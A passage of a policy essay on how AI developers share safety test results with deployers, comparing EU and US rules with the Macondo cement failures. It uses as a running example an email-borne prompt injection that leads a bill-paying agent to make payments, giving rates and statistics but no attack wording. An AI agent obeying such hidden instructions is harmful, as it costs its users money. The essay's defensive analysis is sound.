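A deployer that knows it cannot see inside the model may take more precautions, such as limiting the size of payments, requiring a person to approve new payees and keeping its own records of what the agent did. These precautions do not depend on anyone else being open about what they know. Duhon gave drillers similar advice about untested barriers.

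Unlike the density of Halliburton's cement, some AI test results are dangerous to share. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards, for instance, could help an attacker. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. A developer could misuse this argument to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. Deployers can often do without the dangerous details. The bookkeeping firm needs to know that the model obeys 1 percent of the instructions hidden in emails, but not the wording of the ones that worked.

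## Rules and contracts for passing on AI safety information

European law requires AI developers to give documentation to the companies that build products on their models, but this documentation need not include test results, known failures or past incidents. Stronger European duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. American state laws mostly direct safety information to the public and state officials. Contracts could fill many of the gaps, though a small firm may lack the bargaining power to get the terms it needs.

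| Rule | Who must tell whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Model developer tells companies that build on the model | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer that has signed answers those companies' questions | Yes, but voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers of models and tools tell the maker of a high-risk system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation using a high-risk system tells its maker and the authorities | No |
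| California's SB 53 | Developer tells the public and the state | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer tells the public and the state | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer tells the public, the state and, later, auditors | From 1 January 2027 |

### What European developers must hand over now

In the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a finished AI system, and a "downstream provider" is a company, such as the bookkeeping firm with its bill-paying assistant, that builds a product on someone else's model.

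The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. One covers training and testing, including evaluation results, and goes to regulators on request. The other goes to companies that intend to build on the model, and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its size and architecture, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the kinds of data used to train and test it. A regulator can therefore ask for the results of a failed test, but the bookkeeping firm has no express right to them. The firm could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires knowing about its serious failures, but it would first have to suspect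 a failure.

The duty has two large exceptions. Developers may protect their trade secrets, and most open-source models with published weights are exempt. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the open-source exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), written by independent experts, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission and the EU's AI Board consider it adequate for that purpose, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code includes a form that shows who should receive each item, but the form has no field for test results.

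The Code's more useful commitment requires developers that sign it to publish contact details and to answer a downstream company's request for necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. At Macondo, Morel asked Halliburton for cement data on 1 April 2010, so a 14-day deadline would have fallen on 15 April, four days before the cement job and about when the laboratory got its failed result. The deadline would have given BP a reason to complain if Halliburton didn't reply, but Morel could not have asked about a specific failure he had never heard of.

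These rules have applied since August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Duties that Europe has postponed

The Act's other duties between companies concern high-risk systems, which are defined mainly by their purpose. Software that ranks job applicants would qualify, but an assistant that pays bills probably would not, so the bookkeeping firm could gain little from these duties even after they take effect.

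Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or other component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The parties decide the details, though the European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

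Amendments in July 2026 added a more specific duty. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". This is the closest European counterpart to a duty on Halliburton to report its failed foam tests. But a provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. During the negotiations, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. The adopted paragraph still refers only to the original provider of an AI system.

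Written agreements don't suit some tools, because an agent may choose an online service while it is working, and the service's provider may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that a supplier should owe information only if it has a direct contract with the system's maker concerning that system. Each supplier would then use its own contracts to collect the information it needs from its suppliers.

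Schnurr's proposal would spare companies from negotiating with suppliers they cannot identify. It would also suit large suppliers. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, although he alone is responsible for its conclusions. Macondo shows the weakness of passing information along a chain of companies. The formal route from Halliburton to the drill floor ran through BP, which did not pass on what it knew about the cement. Such a chain works only if the company in the middle has a duty to forward what it receives, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 contains little about this.

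Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system's provider, and then the authorities. If it has reason to think that normal use of the system creates a risk, it must also suspend use. Article 26 does not require anyone to warn other organisations using the same system.

The July amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also postponed the high-risk rules. Articles 25 and 26 are in the part of the Act that will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*.

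Developers of the most advanced models who signed the Code's safety chapter have already agreed to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must report within two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Later reports must analyse the root cause and include any related pattern of near misses. These reports go to regulators, so other developers may not learn of them, just as BP never heard about the Sedco 711 incident that Shell reported to the British regulator.

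### American state laws and the Paris Call

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

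Deployers can read what developers publish under these laws, but none of the three seems to require developers to send anything directly to deployers or tool providers. The laws also focus on disasters. In California, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that sometimes pays the wrong supplier would fall far below that threshold.

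The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, covers more kinds of sharing but creates no legal duty. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, though the text does not specify to whom. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but only recognise the value of companies sharing incidents with each other and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

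The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them, which could still be useful to deployers. Halliburton's laboratory reports were hard to read partly because they used different units from those the engineers used and gave no reference values. A common format could prevent both problems in evaluation reports.

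### Private channels

Most of what a deployer learns about a model comes from the developer's standard documents. System cards describe tests, while usage policies list what customers may not do with the model. A usage policy gives customers responsibility more than information. It may bar them from letting an agent make payments without supervision, but it need not disclose how often the model made mistakes when the developer tested it.

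Developers of hosted models commonly offer fixed versions and announce when they will retire one. The bookkeeping firm learns from the announcement the date by which it must move to a new version. To decide what to test again, the firm would also need to know which behaviours had changed, especially which had got worse.

A contract can require all of this now, before the high-risk rules apply. The bookkeeping firm could ask the developer for safety test results and ask the payment company for notice of any change in what its software does. A large bank might get such terms, but a ten-person firm will usually have to accept the standard contract. Published model terms would help small customers, who could then ask for terms a developer had already accepted elsewhere. The AI Office could write terms for high-risk systems, and other buyers could copy them.

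Large developers also share information among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of them also build products on other companies' models, but the agreement gives no rights to the thousands of deployers outside the group. The agreement is most useful for weaknesses that several developers' models share.

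That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with their own safety tests and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Both findings would have helped a deployer choose a model. Neither company had to reveal how it trained its models, because the other could test them through the kind of access customers use. The tests covered models already on sale, so they could not have warned anyone before release.

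### Sending failed results as well as passes

The record of the Macondo cement tests suggests that suppliers should send buyers their failed results too. A buyer who sees only the passes cannot tell how many attempts they took. If the tests are independent:

chance of at least one pass = 1 − (chance of failing one test)^(number of tests)

If a bad product passes one test in five by luck, it has a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8^4) of passing at least once in four tests, the number Halliburton ran. The one-in-five rate is invented, and Halliburton changed its recipe and method between tests, but the calculation shows why a single good result means little without the other results.

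AI developers that sell in Europe must already keep their evaluation results for the regulator, so collecting them should take little extra work. Choosing what to send is harder, because developers test many unfinished versions of a model and a customer who received every result would miss the important ones. Developers could send all the safety results for the version on sale, plus any earlier failures that later tests haven't shown to be fixed.

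Halliburton argued that its February tests were only pilots, and an AI developer could similarly object that a failure came from an unfinished version. The suggested rule would let the developer leave out failures it had fixed and retested. Under that rule, Halliburton would still have had to report the 13 April failure as soon as it had the result, because it did not yet have a good one.

Deployers can usually do without the details that would help an attacker, but a few results, such as those on biological weapons, may be too dangerous to share even in outline. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could verify sensitive information and keep it confidential. The deployer would then have to rely on the third party's judgement, but not solely on the developer's claims.

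### Printing the pass criteria

Adding a column for the required result next to the actual one would be simple, but deciding what to put in it is harder. The American Petroleum Institute's signs of unstable foam had no numerical limits, and many AI risks have no agreed limits either. The right limit also depends on the product. A model that follows 1 percent of hidden instructions may be tolerable in an assistant that summarises news, but not in one that can spend money.

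The developer should therefore print the limit it used and let each deployer set a stricter one. It should also print the number of trials. When a test produces no failures at all, statisticians use a rule of thumb for the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

A model that resists all 100 hidden instructions in a test could still obey up to about 3 percent of such instructions. If the bookkeeping firm's customers receive 2,000 hostile emails a year, the model could obey up to 60, before counting any that the payment company's checks stop. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. These estimates assume that the trials resemble real attacks, but criminals will look for methods the developer did not try.

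A developer might choose a lenient limit so that its model always passes, or relax the limit after seeing the result. Printing the limit at least lets customers notice. American offshore rules go further for the negative pressure test by requiring the operator to get the regulator's approval to change the test's criteria. An AI contract could require the developer to set its limits before testing and report any later change.

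### Naming who must hear about an anomaly

Under BP's decision tree, the men on the rig were reportedly supposed to call Guide if a pressure test was unsuccessful. They decided that the test had succeeded, so the instruction didn't apply. An instruction to call is more reliable if it depends on a reading rather than on someone's interpretation of it.

The bookkeeping firm could write similar triggers for its assistant. If the assistant tried to pay a new bank account after reading an email from an unknown sender, the software would hold the payment and alert a named person at the firm. If the payment tool reported success but no money moved, that person would call a named contact at the payment company. Schnurr recommends that contracts between suppliers and makers of high-risk systems include contact points for urgent questions. The same clause would work for ordinary products.

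Staffing is the main cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person available around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A small firm could instead let the software hold payments overnight until someone arrives. A developer with 100,000 customers who each raise one alarm a year would receive about 274 alarms a day, so it would need to sort them automatically and keep its specialists for anomalies that several customers had reported.

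A name and a telephone number are also not enough if the work can continue without that person's approval, as it could with Hafle. The payment should therefore stay on hold until the named person approves it and records why. Holding payments over false alarms would annoy customers, so a hold makes sense only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

### Sending lessons to every user of a component

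An AI developer that hosts its model has an account for every direct customer, so it could spread the lessons of an incident more widely than Transocean did after Sedco 711, and at low cost. It could email these customers a short notice and attach the same notice to the affected version of the model, where their software could read it automatically. Tool providers could do this through the registries from which people download their tools.

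Transocean's document system alerted only subscribers, so an AI developer should also send the notice to customers who have not asked for it. To avoid sending them too many, the developer could limit compulsory notices to incidents that caused harm or nearly did. It could also state in the first line which products may be affected, using a description such as "agents that can make payments", which would be more useful there than a version number.

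A public notice may be the only way to reach users of open-weight models and freely copied tools. Companies that buy through an intermediary are easier to reach if the intermediary's contract requires it to forward the notice. Schnurr also suggests an industry database of incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The database would help a company learn from incidents involving products it does not use, which no supplier has a reason to tell it about.

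Criminals can also learn about a weakness from a warning before customers have protected themselves. In cybersecurity, people who find a fault usually give the affected companies time to fix it before publishing the details. An AI developer could first tell its customers which function to switch off, and explain the cause once it had corrected the model. Criminals may work out the weakness from the first notice, but they may also have found it already, and customers who have not heard about it cannot defend themselves.

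### Trade secrets and liability

Trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding most of this information. A deployer needs to know how a model behaves, not how the developer trained it, and the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic showed that testers can learn about a model's behavior without learning the details of its training. Poor results are also commercially sensitive because competitors may quote them. A confidentiality agreement can deal with this for a few large customers, but a developer with a million customers has to assume that anything it sends to all of them will become public.

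Liability is a more serious objection. If a developer sends a customer a failed result, the message is evidence that the developer knew about the problem, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody write it down. Kierans and colleagues argue that good safety documentation can reduce a responsible developer's exposure. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the rest of the industry did less. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner could not excuse the lack of a working radio receiver by showing that other tugs lacked one too. They also cite research from the nuclear industry in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce liability.

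That evidence concerns a company's general safety practices, so it only partly addresses a lawyer's worry about one bad test. Disclosure also helps the developer because a customer who ignored a clear warning will bear more of the blame. But a developer could try to protect itself by sending long, vague warnings that nobody reads. Halliburton's report of 18 April, which gave its "SEVERE" gas flow prediction on page 18, shows how little such a warning achieves.

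Ordinary liability also gives a supplier little reason to disclose a danger that might never cause harm, as the ruling on Halliburton's cement showed. A contract could make withholding a failed test result a breach in itself and require the supplier to pay a fixed sum whether or not anything went wrong. The buyer would need a right to inspect the supplier's test records, or it would rarely discover a breach.
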